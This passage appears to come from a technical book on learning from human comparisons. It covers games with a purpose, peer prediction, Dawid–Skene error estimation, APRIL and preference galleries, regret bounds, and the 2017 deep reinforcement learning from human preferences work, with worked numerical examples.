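### Matchin and other people's taste

Most people would accept "purse" as a correct label for a picture of a purse, but they may disagree about which of two pictures is nicer. *Matchin* (Hacker and von Ahn, 2009) adapts the ESP Game to these judgements of taste. It shows two players the same two images, and each clicks on the one they think their partner would prefer. They score if they choose the same image.

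Tens of thousands of people played the game and made millions of judgements. In *Learning Consensus Opinion*, Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin (2009) used a similar game at Microsoft to compare image search results, and collected about 18 million preferences in 34 days.

Hacker and von Ahn compared several methods of turning the judgements into one ranking of all the images. A well-known method is Arpad Elo's rating system for chess players, which Luon, Aperjis and Huberman mention as a way of ranking pictures from a matching game. If one picture is rated 1,600 and another 1,500, Elo's formula gives the first a 64% chance of winning a comparison. With a common setting, the first picture gains 11.5 points if it wins and loses 20.5 if it doesn't, and the other picture's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with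 each 400-point difference in rating multiplying the odds by ten, so Elo's system fits that model one comparison at a time.

Such a ranking is harder to interpret, because players were predicting someone else's taste. Suppose 60% of people prefer a beach to a portrait, and everyone knows it. If players clicked on their own favourite, the beach would win 60% of the time, and the estimated gap in utility would be ln(60/40), or 0.41. But players who want to match should all click on the beach. The records would then show everyone choosing the beach, even though 40% of people prefer the portrait.

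Players can also be wrong about what most people like. If they all overestimate the popularity of beaches, they will match on beaches, and those matches will count as evidence that beaches are popular. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes described a similar problem with a newspaper contest in which readers won by choosing the faces most other readers chose. Clever entrants would pick the faces they expected others to pick, even if they themselves found different ones prettier.

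Players still relied partly on their own taste, however. Hacker and von Ahn found that they could predict a player's gender with high probability from choices on a specially selected set of images. Men and women were both guessing the taste of a random stranger, so they would have made the same choices if they had all known what strangers like. Matchin's data therefore probably mix people's own preferences with their beliefs about other people's. Such data might be good enough for choosing a website's front-page picture, but less so for recommending a couch to someone with unusual taste.

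### Agreement rewards the obvious answer

The ESP Game has a related problem. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) gives the example of a player who recognises a tree as an oak. Typing "oak" wastes time if the partner is much more likely to type "tree" or "green".

Jain and Parkes (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose*, proved a version of this claim. In their model, each player chooses whether to think only of common words or also of rarer ones, and then decides in what order to type the words that come to mind. If every match is worth the same and players prefer to match early, it is an equilibrium for both to think only of common words and type the most common first, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This holds even though thinking of rare words takes no extra effort in the model. However, the model leaves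 out taboo words.

Robertson and colleagues found the expected repetition in about 14,500 labelled images from Google's version of the game. Of the images labelled "guy", 81% also had the label "man". Colours made up more than 10% of the taboo words.

They then built a program that played the game without seeing the image. It used only the taboo words to estimate which label was likely to come next. It scored each possible label by multiplying how common the label was overall by a separate factor for each taboo word, based on how often that word had come before the label on other images. When the taboo words were "car" and "suv", the program tried "wheels" and "vehicle" before matching its partner on "truck".

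In 205 test games with human partners, the program matched on 69% of 1,335 images. It matched on 81% of the 1,105 images with at least one taboo word, so it matched on only about one in ten of the other 230. The researchers conclude that players need no understanding of the image to agree on labels, but this is true only after people who could see the image have supplied the first ones. The program's success is still a good reason to doubt the value of the later labels.

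### Taboo words and rewards for surprise

Taboo words were meant to prevent repetition, but the program used them as its clues. Robertson and colleagues measured how surprising each label was, given the labels before it, as −log₂ p, where p is the probability their model gave the label. A label with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. The average fell from 9.2 bits for an image's first label to 7.5 for its fifth, so the model typically gave the fifth label about three times the probability it gave the first.

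Players thought of less obvious words if they kept guessing. Their first guess for an image averaged 8.7 bits, and their fifth and later guesses averaged 11.7 bits. But the game moves on after the first match, so it often doesn't accept these later words.

Taboo words can also influence what players think of. In an experiment reported in *Don't Look Here*, Bodoff and Vaknin (2013) found that players tended to suggest words related to the taboo words. This reduced the variety of labels, as seeing earlier suggestions did in the company-name task.

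Google gave more points for labels it considered specific, but this barely affected the best strategy. Robertson and colleagues found that a program trying to maximise its score and one trying to maximise its number of matches chose the same first word 95% of the time. They suggested awarding −log₂ p points for a match, where p is the probability the model assigns to the word, so that players earn more for less predictable words.

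Suppose a photograph of a frigate bird has the taboo word "sky". The model gives "bird" a probability of 1 in 8 and "frigate bird" a probability of 1 in 1,024, so matching on them earns 3 and 10 points. If 60% of partners would type "bird" and 20% would type "frigate bird", the expected scores are 1.8 and 2.0. The specific word is slightly better, although it would be a poor choice if every match earned the same score. The rule rewards words that are hard to guess from the taboo words but likely to occur to someone who can see the picture.

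Jain and Parkes likewise found that if players care more about matching on rare words than about matching early, typing the most common words first is no longer always an equilibrium. Neither result shows how real players would respond to a new scoring rule.

A wider group of payment rules, called peer prediction, uses other people's answers to judge how informative an answer is. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the original version in 2005. A simpler version, based on a 2013 proposal by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, compares two people's answers to several questions. It pays them 1 if they give the same answer to the same question, and subtracts 1 if one person's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question.

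Suppose two people judge whether couches look comfortable, half the couches do, and each person is right 80% of the time. They agree about the same couch 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and about different couches 50% of the time. The rule subtracts the second rate from the first, so they earn 0.18 on average. If both always answer "comfortable", they agree every time in both comparisons and earn nothing. The rule therefore removes the reward for an answer that is popular regardless of the item.

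But it doesn't show whether people are answering the intended question. If half the couches are brown, and both people call the brown ones comfortable and the others uncomfortable, they agree about every couch and earn 0.5, which is more than they would earn by judging comfort honestly.

### Estimating each worker's error rate

The rules above are meant to improve the answers through rewards. Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a statistical alternative in 1979. They were interested in doctors who disagree about the same patient, but their method also works for paid workers. It simultaneously estimates how often each person is wrong and what the correct answers are, using only the answers people gave.

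A simplified example shows how this is possible. Ann, Ben and Cal each judge the same large set of couches, half of which are comfortable. Each worker is as reliable on comfortable couches as on uncomfortable ones, and their mistakes are independent. Two workers who are right with probabilities p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is pq + (1−p)(1−q). Define a worker's edge as 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Twice the rate of agreement, minus 1, then equals the product of the two workers' edges.

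| Pair | Rate of agreement | Product of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 74% | 0.48 |
| Ann and Cal | 58% | 0.16 |
| Ben and Cal | 56% | 0.12 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Ann's edge, 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. Her edge is therefore 0.8, so she is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal.

Suppose Ann calls a couch comfortable and Ben and Cal disagree. Her answer multiplies the odds that it is comfortable by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Ben's divides them by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and Cal's divides them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The resulting odds are 1.5 to 1, so there is a 60% chance the couch is comfortable even though most of the workers said it wasn't. Majority voting would be right about 88% of the time in this example, compared with 90% for the weighted answers.

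Dawid and Skene's full model gives each worker a separate error rate for each true answer, since a worker may often fail to recognise comfortable couches but rarely call uncomfortable ones comfortable. A program can start by treating the majority answers as correct and counting how often each worker disagrees with them. It then uses these error rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is true, recalculates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

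The method needs an outside assumption that people are usually right, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce exactly the same table with every answer reversed. The method also assumes that each item has one true answer, so it counts a person with unusual taste as often wrong.

### When workers ask the same chatbot

The assumption that workers make their mistakes independently is becoming harder to defend. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model on a text summarisation task. For *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed people on Prolific, a marketplace for research studies, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The researchers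 also found that answers written by models were more alike than answers people had written before ChatGPT existed.

These figures come from writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most effort. A click in Matchin takes less time than asking a chatbot, so people may cheat less on comparisons. But a program can also complete a whole survey by itself. Sean Westwood built one and described it in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025). It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch people who aren't reading carefully.

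Comparing answers with the majority may not catch such a program either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to one person's score in the odd-one-out tests.

Shared mistakes can do more damage than careless ones. Suppose Ben and Cal both copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is right on 70% of the couches, while Ann judges for herself and is right on 90%. Ben and Cal now agree every time, and each agrees with Ann 66% of the time. The product of edges is 0.32 for each pair that includes Ann and 1 for Ben and Cal. The earlier calculation then gives Ann an edge of 0.32, or an accuracy of 66%, and Ben and Cal an accuracy of 100%. The method therefore ignores the best judge and accepts all the chatbot's mistakes.

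Peer prediction has the same weakness. If the chatbot calls half the couches comfortable, Ben and Cal earn 0.5 on average, compared with 0.18 for two honest people who are each right 80% of the time. Two ESP players who used the same image model could also match repeatedly.

Adding more workers helps only if enough of them answer independently. When a task has correct answers, a shop could test workers on a few couches whose answers it already knew, and would find that Ben and Cal were wrong 30% of the time. If the target is whether a couch looks comfortable, any answer key has to come from people, so the shop would first need some judgements from people it could watch while they answered.

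## APRIL, an agent trained on a few dozen rankings

A robot can learn from one expert who watches it. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag worked on this for swarm robotics, in which many simple robots work together. Suppose an expert wants a swarm to spread out evenly over a field. The goal describes the whole swarm, but each robot needs its own rule for acting, and the expert doesn't know how to reward one robot for a single movement. The expert can't demonstrate the right behaviour for one robot either, and simulations of swarms are too slow and inaccurate to replace tests on real robots. But the expert can watch two attempts and say which was better.

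*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) proposed a method that uses only such judgements and needs no simulator. The paper tested it on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), short for active preference-learning based reinforcement learning, added active query selection so that the expert would have to rank fewer attempts.

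### Demonstration, ranking and self-training

In each round, the robot runs a policy in front of the expert, who says whether this demonstration is better than the best one so far. In the self-training step that follows, the robot updates its estimate of what the expert likes and searches for a new policy to demonstrate. It can try many policies during this step, but the expert makes only one comparison per round.

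To learn from the comparisons, the program needs a description of each demonstration. The policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Its weights are an obvious but poor description, because the expert judges only behaviour, and two networks with nearly identical weights can behave very differently. For example, a tiny change in one weight can make a robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right and end up in a different part of the maze.

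APRIL describes a demonstration by a list, u, of the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster of similar combinations of sensor and motor readings. A program forms these clusters as the robot moves, and nobody has to name them or decide which ones matter. If a later policy leads the robot into a new kind of situation, the program adds a cluster and sets its fraction to 0 for all earlier demonstrations.

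The estimated utility of a demonstration is the inner product ⟨w, u⟩, where w contains one number for each cluster. A positive number means that the expert seems to like time spent in that cluster. This model is simple enough to learn from a few rankings, but the time shares in u don't record the order of events. The utility of an even mix of two behaviours is also always the average of their separate utilities, so the program can't represent an expert who prefers the mix to either.

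### One update with three clusters

Suppose the three clusters are driving across open floor, pushing against a wall, and turning. In the first demonstration, the robot drives 20% of the time and pushes against a wall 80% of the time, so u₀ = (0.2, 0.8, 0). In the second, it drives 70% of the time and pushes 30% of the time, so u₁ = (0.7, 0.3, 0). The expert prefers the second demonstration.

Each answer becomes a ranking constraint, which requires the better demonstration's utility to exceed the worse one's by at least 1. Many choices of w satisfy it, and the program picks the one with the smallest squared length. Since experts can contradict themselves, it may fall short of a constraint by an amount ξ at a cost. The full problem is to minimise

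F(w) = ½‖w‖² + C·Σξ, subject to ⟨w, u_better⟩ − ⟨w, u_worse⟩ ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0 for every answer

with C set to 100 in the experiments. In the example, the two demonstrations differ by (0.5, −0.5, 0), and the solution is w = (1, −1, 0). The first demonstration then has a utility of −0.6 and the second 0.4. One answer has taught the program that driving is good and pushing against walls is bad. Turning gets a weight of 0 because neither demonstration contained any.

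### Choosing the next demonstration

If the robot looked only for the policy with the highest utility under w, it would have no reason to try turning. The 2011 method dealt with this by adding a bonus for differing from earlier demonstrations. APRIL instead considers every w that fits the answers so far, including some that assign high utility to turning.

The expected utility of selection is the utility of whichever demonstration the expert would prefer, the new one or the current best, averaged over all these possible w. A new demonstration scores higher if it might be much better than the current best, and the chance that it is worse doesn't lower its score, because the expert can keep the old one.

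Calculating that average exactly is impractical with many clusters, so APRIL solves the ranking problem twice. It finds w⁺ on the assumption that the expert will prefer the new demonstration u, and w⁻ on the assumption that the expert will keep the current best, u*. It also needs to know how plausible each outcome is. A high value of F means that the answers are hard to reconcile by the required margin, so APRIL uses 1/F as a rough measure of plausibility:

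score = ⟨w⁺, u⟩ / F(w⁺) + ⟨w⁻, u*⟩ / F(w⁻)

For a policy, the program averages this over several trial runs. The table compares two candidates in the example. A drives slightly better, and B spends half its time turning.

| Candidate | Time shares | Utility under the current w | Utility of candidate if preferred, and F | Utility of old best if kept, and F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.60 | 3.00, F = 25 | 0.40, F = 121 | 0.12 |
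| B | (0.45, 0.05, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.73, F = 2.3 | 1.07, F = 2.3 | 0.77 |

APRIL would demonstrate B, although the current w rates A higher. That seems sensible, since the answer about A is almost certain and the answer about B would settle whether turning is good. However, the choice depends on the approximation, which uses values of 1/F that don't add up to 1 as probabilities would. If the program rescaled them to add up to 1, A would score 2.55 and B only 0.90. In effect, the unscaled formula penalises demonstrations that closely resemble the current best.

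Akrour and colleagues tested the approximation on an artificial problem with a hidden w and 1,000 possible demonstrations. The approximation chose about as well as a much slower calculation that averaged over 10,000 sampled values of w. As they raised the number of dimensions from 10 to 100, the approximation got somewhat worse and picking at random became more competitive.

### Preference galleries and Gaussian processes

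The expected utility of selection comes from Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier's work on online recommendations. APRIL was also modeled on a method that Eric Brochu and his colleagues had developed for designers. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) calls this method a "preference gallery" and traces it to 2007.

Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas applied the method to animated smoke in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design* (2010). Their animation program had 12 settings, such as the speed of the smoke rings, and these interacted in confusing ways. Users could recognise the smoke they wanted but struggled to find the numbers that produced it. The gallery showed a few animations, the user said which were better, and the program picked the next few.

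An answer about two animations is useful only if it also gives information about others. A Gaussian process makes this possible by modeling the unknown utilities of all the animations with a joint normal distribution. A kernel determines how strongly two utilities are correlated, with values near 1 for animations with almost identical settings and near 0 for those with very different ones.

Suppose the user prefers r to c, the program estimates their utilities as 0.5 and −0.5, and the kernel value between them is about 0. A new design has kernel values of 0.8 with r and 0.1 with c. Its predicted utility is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the variance of the prediction is 1 − 0.8² − 0.1² = 0.35. A design unlike either has a predicted utility of 0 and a variance of 1.

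To choose between them, the program calculates each design's expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best design so far, counting it as zero whenever it would be worse. The expected improvement is 0.17 for the design near r and 0.20 for the unfamiliar one. The program would show the unfamiliar design first, because its utility is so uncertain that it could be much better.

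Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced this way of learning preferences in 2005. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) points out that it is equivalent to using a kernel on pairs of objects. If k is the kernel on single objects, the kernel relating the answer to "a or b?" to the answer to "c or d?" is k(a,c) + k(b,d) − k(a,d) − k(b,c). Swapping a and b reverses its sign, as it should.

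Brochu and colleagues tested the gallery by showing people a target animation and asking them to find it, with four settings free to vary. They measured error as the distance between the settings people chose and the target's settings. The kernel has its own settings, which control how quickly similarity falls off as each animation setting changes. Either an expert chose these or the program learned them from earlier sessions.

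| Method | Rounds | Animations viewed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, kernel set by an expert | 12.4 | 22.7 | 0.44 |
| Pairs, kernel learned from earlier sessions | 8.5 | 14.4 | 0.36 |
| Galleries of four, learned kernel | 7.6 | 24.9 | 0.22 |
| Scores for single animations | 28.4 | 28.4 | 0.31 |

The researchers conclude that scoring was less accurate and took more animations. Both are true compared with galleries of four, but people who gave scores ended up slightly closer to the target than people who compared pairs, after looking at twice as many animations. The errors varied a lot between sessions, so the smaller differences in the last column may be due to chance.

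In another test, people looked for an animation they had in mind. After the program had learned from 15 sessions which settings usually produced good smoke, the average number of rounds per search fell from 11.3 to 6.5. The faster sessions all came second, so practice may explain some of the gain.

The kernel helps because similar settings usually produce similar smoke, so the same method would fail on a robot's network weights.

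### A car, a tumour and a simulated expert

The 2012 paper tested APRIL on two standard problems. In the first, an underpowered car sits in a valley and must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. The policy network had 37 weights. In the second, a policy sets a cancer patient's drug dose each month for a year. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, which in turn makes the tumour grow. This network had 397 weights.

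In both experiments, a program did the ranking in place of a human expert. In the car problem, it preferred the car that reached the top sooner or, if neither reached it, the one that came closer. In the cancer problem, it preferred the treatment with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end of the year. Akrour and colleagues say that neither problem has a reward function, but the simulated expert's rule could easily serve as one, so both targets are stand-ins for one that cannot be written as a program.

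The researchers compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstration and then looks for a policy that does well on it. It received a complete expert demonstration at the start, while APRIL got only one yes-or-no answer per round. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy after about 7 rounds for the car and in the second round for the cancer treatment. APRIL caught up after about 15 rounds in both, averaged over 101 runs. The researchers summarise this as needing "a couple dozen bits of information".

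The other baseline, CMA-ES, is an evolutionary algorithm that searches the network weights directly. It never caught up with APRIL in the rounds allowed. This is a weak comparison, because such algorithms normally need far more than a few dozen trials to adjust 37 weights, let alone 397. A better baseline would have kept APRIL's time shares but chosen the demonstrations at random or by the 2011 rule. Without it, we can't tell how much of APRIL's success came from choosing demonstrations well.

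The simulated expert's rankings were also always consistent. Akrour and colleagues left the effect of inconsistent rankings for later work. Neither test included the swarm that motivated the method. Still, the experiments show that a few consistent rankings can be enough when the behaviour is simple and the description suits it.

### Ranking actions, trajectories or policies

An expert can judge behaviour shorter or longer than one demonstration. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) ranks the actions available in a single state. The program tries each action, follows the current policy to the end of the episode, and ranks the actions by their outcomes. It then learns to predict the ranking in other states, and a new policy takes the top-ranked action in each state. The program repeats the process with the improved policy.

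Ranking actions shows directly which decision was good, whereas APRIL has to infer this from a judgment of the whole demonstration. But ranking actions requires running every action in many states, which takes a simulator or a lot of time. An expert who can judge the swarm's final arrangement may also have no opinion about a single movement.

*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) gives annotated chess games as a natural source of such rankings. Commentators mark a move as good, dubious or a blunder without saying how much each is worth. The researchers also object to made-up numbers, such as the reward of −60 that an earlier study of the cancer problem gave to the patient's death, which nothing in medicine determines.

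They also allow some trajectories to be incomparable. If one treatment leaves a smaller tumour and another causes less toxicity, a doctor may refuse to rank them. APRIL's simulated expert avoided this problem by adding tumour size and toxicity, which assumes that one unit of tumour is as bad as one unit of toxicity.

Without numbers, a program can't compare policies by their average reward, so Fürnkranz and colleagues compare the chances of reaching each outcome or something better. Suppose outcome D is best, A is worst, and B and C lie between them but can't be compared with each other. One policy leads to A, B, C and D with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%, and another leads to them with probabilities of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. The first has a 70% chance of an outcome at least as good as B, compared with 50% for the second. For C the chances are 70% and 20%, and for D they are 50%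 and 10%. The first policy is better because its chance is higher in every case. Often, though, each policy has the higher chance for some outcomes, and the method then leaves them unranked.

In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used comparisons of trajectories to estimate the policy's parameters instead of a utility for behaviour. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) write that the 2012 method keeps a probability distribution over those parameters and samples from it to decide how to act. They add that such methods usually need either more samples or an expert to design the parameters. This fits Akrour and colleagues' reason for not using network weights.

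Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ranked whole policies in an evolutionary search. A policy can do well once by luck, so one pair of trajectories may not show which policy is better. Their selection operator is a racing algorithm, which compares sample runs of the candidates until it can pick the best ones with high probability. The method doesn't need a utility function and can handle cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. But without a utility function, it can't predict how well a new policy would do, so every generation needs fresh comparisons. APRIL needs so few rankings partly because it makes the stronger assumption that one w accounts for all of them.

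### Guarantees for a finite number of states

APRIL came with no proof that it would find a good policy. Novoseller and colleagues proved what they believed was the first such guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. Their program keeps one probability distribution over what each action does in each state and another over the rewards. In each round, it draws two guesses about both from these distributions, runs the best policy for each guess, and receives a preference between the two resulting trajectories. Early guesses differ widely, so the program tries many different policies. The guesses become more alike as it collects more preferences.

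The guarantee bounds regret, the total reward lost by not following the best policy from the start. With S states, A actions and T steps, regret eventually grows no faster than S√(2AT·log A), with high probability. Taking four times as many steps doubles this bound, so the bound on average loss per step halves.

The proof assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite and that a trajectory's utility is the sum of the rewards for its steps. It also assumes that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is one half plus the scaled difference in their utilities, so a scaled difference of 0.1 gives 60% and 0.5 gives certainty. The probability therefore follows a straight line instead of the Bradley–Terry curve. The result holds only in the long run, so an expert can't use it to work out how many comparisons will be enough.

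In simulations with noisy answers computed from hidden rewards, the method did about as well as one that was given every reward. Versions with Gaussian processes often did best, although the proof doesn't cover them.

Regret counts every bad demonstration during learning. That makes sense for a clinical trial, where each attempt affects a patient, but a robot's owner may care only about the final policy. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies the second case. Its program starts with old comparisons and then collects new ones. It accounts for how deliberately the original rater chose and how well that rater knew the true rewards.

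With K rounds of new comparisons and H steps in each trajectory, the final policy's shortfall is at most on the order of √(S²AH³/K), ignoring logarithms. This bound assumes that the numbers of states (S) and actions (A) are again finite, that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the best policy has some chance of visiting every state at every step. In practice the program needs estimates of the rater's two qualities, though the researchers also tested it with wrong estimates.

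They also conclude that the shortfall shrinks exponentially as the number of old comparisons grows. This calls for caution because their formula has no explicit term for how many states those comparisons cover, which the researchers acknowledge matters. With 200 old comparisons from a near-perfect rater, the formula multiplies the squared shortfall by less than 10⁻²⁰, almost regardless of how many states there are. But 200 comparisons aren't enough to identify the right action in each of a million unrelated states.

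### Kernel rewards and one answer per episode

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so these guarantees don't apply to it directly. One remedy is to use a kernel to apply what the program learns about one behaviour to others, as in the smoke gallery. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) did this for a robot arm that plays a form of mini-golf with eight targets. They described each shot by its speed and angle and used a Gaussian process to estimate the reward for every combination.

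A reward of the form ⟨w, u⟩ can't be higher for a target in the middle than for those on both sides, but a Gaussian process can. To use one, the designer has to choose a small number of features. The method also assumes that the same actions always produce the same trajectory and that people's errors follow a bell curve.

The program chooses pairs of shots by expected information gain, as the crowd kernel did for triplets. This favors questions that the person should find easy but whose answers the program can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this rule gives the lowest possible score to a question that shows the same shot twice. Some earlier rules could choose such questions, even though the answers are worthless.

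Bıyık and colleagues then let people teach the robot their own preferences. Unlike in the APRIL experiments, the target came from real people. With the full method, the learned rewards predicted 74% of answers to new questions, compared with 62% for a linear reward and 62% for a Gaussian process with random questions. People gave the robot's final behaviour an average rating of 6.9 with the full method, 5.1 with random questions and 3.4 with the linear reward. Choosing the questions well therefore improved both the predictions and the ratings.

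In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) proved that a program can learn a policy from preferences between pairs of runs, with an expected return that approaches the best possible as the number of preferences grows. In each episode, the program runs two policies from the same starting state and receives one answer about which run is preferred. The authors assumed that a known kernel describes both the rewards and the effects of actions, and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with the return as utility.

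The speed depends on β = 1 + 2ν/d, where ν measures how smooth the functions are and d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state and an action. Leaving out logarithms, the bound on the average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to

K^(−(β−1)² / (2β(β+1)))

For the car in the valley, d is 3 (position, speed and acceleration). With ν set to 2.5, a common choice, the exponent is about −0.14, so halving the bound takes about 130 times as many comparisons. An expert who had ranked 15 demonstrations would have to rank about 2,000 to halve the bound. With ten dimensions and the same ν, halving it takes about a billion times as many comparisons.

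The bound also contains a factor that depends on how much information an answer can provide. If one trajectory is far better than the other, almost everyone will prefer it, so the answer provides little information about the size of the gap. With rewards between 0 and 1 and H steps per episode, this factor is e^H + 2 + e^(−H). It is about 22,000 for 10 steps and 485 million for 20, and the car experiment allowed 1,000 steps.

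These figures are upper limits, so a program may learn much faster. The 15 rounds in the car experiment suggest this, though APRIL is a different method and its expert never made a mistake. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether their bound is the best possible. The techniques with the best known rates for ordinary rewards divide the states into small regions and learn about each separately, which doesn't work when a single answer covers a whole trajectory.

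## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences in 2017

APRIL scored behaviour with a weighted sum of the shares of time spent in each kind of situation, so it needed a short list of situations that covered everything the expert cared about. A video game is hard to reduce to such a list. Four successive screens contain 28,224 numbers even after being shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels each, and whether a ball will hit a paddle depends on many of those numbers together. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the screens directly as input. This network is a reward model, a function that is trained on human comparisons and then scores new behaviour in the human's place.

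The team also had people compare clips of one or two seconds instead of whole demonstrations, and a typical answer took three to five seconds. The team estimates that it collected about 100 times as many comparisons as the APRIL team, using less than ten times as much human time.

### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes asynchronously. In the first, the agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that a reward model predicts. In the second, a program shows a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, and the person picks one, calls it a tie, or clicks "can't tell". In the third, the program refits the reward model to the answers so far. The agent therefore keeps training while the person compares clips, and its reward changes as the model is refitted.

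This arrangement makes human feedback affordable. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, and 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 of those steps, or 0.55%. The reward model scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage, and concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring little benefit.

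### Fitting the reward model

The model predicts a reward for each step, and the program adds these up over a clip. The two clips' totals serve as their utilities in the Bradley–Terry model, which gives a probability P that the person prefers the first. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the sum, over all comparisons, of

loss = −[μ₁·ln P + μ₂·ln(1 − P)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if they chose the second, and ½ each for a tie. The program discards pairs that the person couldn't compare.

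If the predicted totals are 2 and 1, the model gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the person does prefer the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second. If the person judges the clips a tie, the loss is 0.81, and making the predicted totals equal would lower it to 0.69.

A comparison doesn't identify which moment in a clip earned the preference. The model can only learn this from many comparisons, for example when people repeatedly prefer clips in which a shot hits an enemy ship. Comparisons always leave the zero point of the rewards arbitrary, so the program centres the rewards on zero. It also scales them to a fixed spread before using them to train the policy.

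People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. If the predicted totals differ by 10 and the person picks the "wrong" clip, the loss is about 3 instead of 10. More importantly, the loss is almost flat at that point, so one slip hardly changes the model. But when the model is confident and mistaken, a correct answer hardly changes it either.

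### Choosing clips by disagreement

The program keeps three reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the person's answers, and trains the policy on the average of their predictions. To choose which pairs of clips to show the person, it draws ten times as many as it needs and picks those on which the three predictions vary most.

If three models put the chance that the person prefers the first clip at 90%, 50% and 10%, the answer will be evidence against at least one of them. If all three put it at 50%, the answer is just as hard to predict, but it can't favor one model over another. The crowd kernel's information gain depends on the same distinction between disagreement and shared uncertainty.

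Christiano and colleagues call their method of choosing clips by disagreement between reward models a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than picking clips at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found no improvement over random choice in later Atari experiments and went back to a single reward model (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). But Lee, Smith and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement clearly helped a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk, even though more of the chosen pairs were ties (*B-Pref*, 2021). The benefit seems to depend on the task. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still uses random questions as the baseline on 12 control tasks.

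### Robots and games with a hidden score

In most of the experiments, the hidden rewards of eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games stood in for targets that cannot be written as a program. The researchers also removed indirect clues to these rewards. They blacked out the score on the screen and stopped ending an attempt when the robot fell over, since the agent could have learned from the ending alone that falling is bad.

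On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to an agent trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on a four-legged "ant" robot. There they were more useful, apparently because people had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

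The games were harder. With simulated answers, the agent matched or nearly matched ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, did so more slowly on Seaquest and Q*bert, and never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human answers were often about as useful as a set of simulated answers 40% smaller. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes other cars, so it rarely scores, but people rewarded it for getting closer to the car ahead.

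Each of these human results comes from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the answers on two robot tasks. The contractors followed written rules. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further right, and to break ties by height. A program could apply such a rule. The results therefore show that a neural network can recover a simple hidden reward from a few hundred or a few thousand imperfect comparisons, but not how well the method works when the judges have no rule.

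### The backflip

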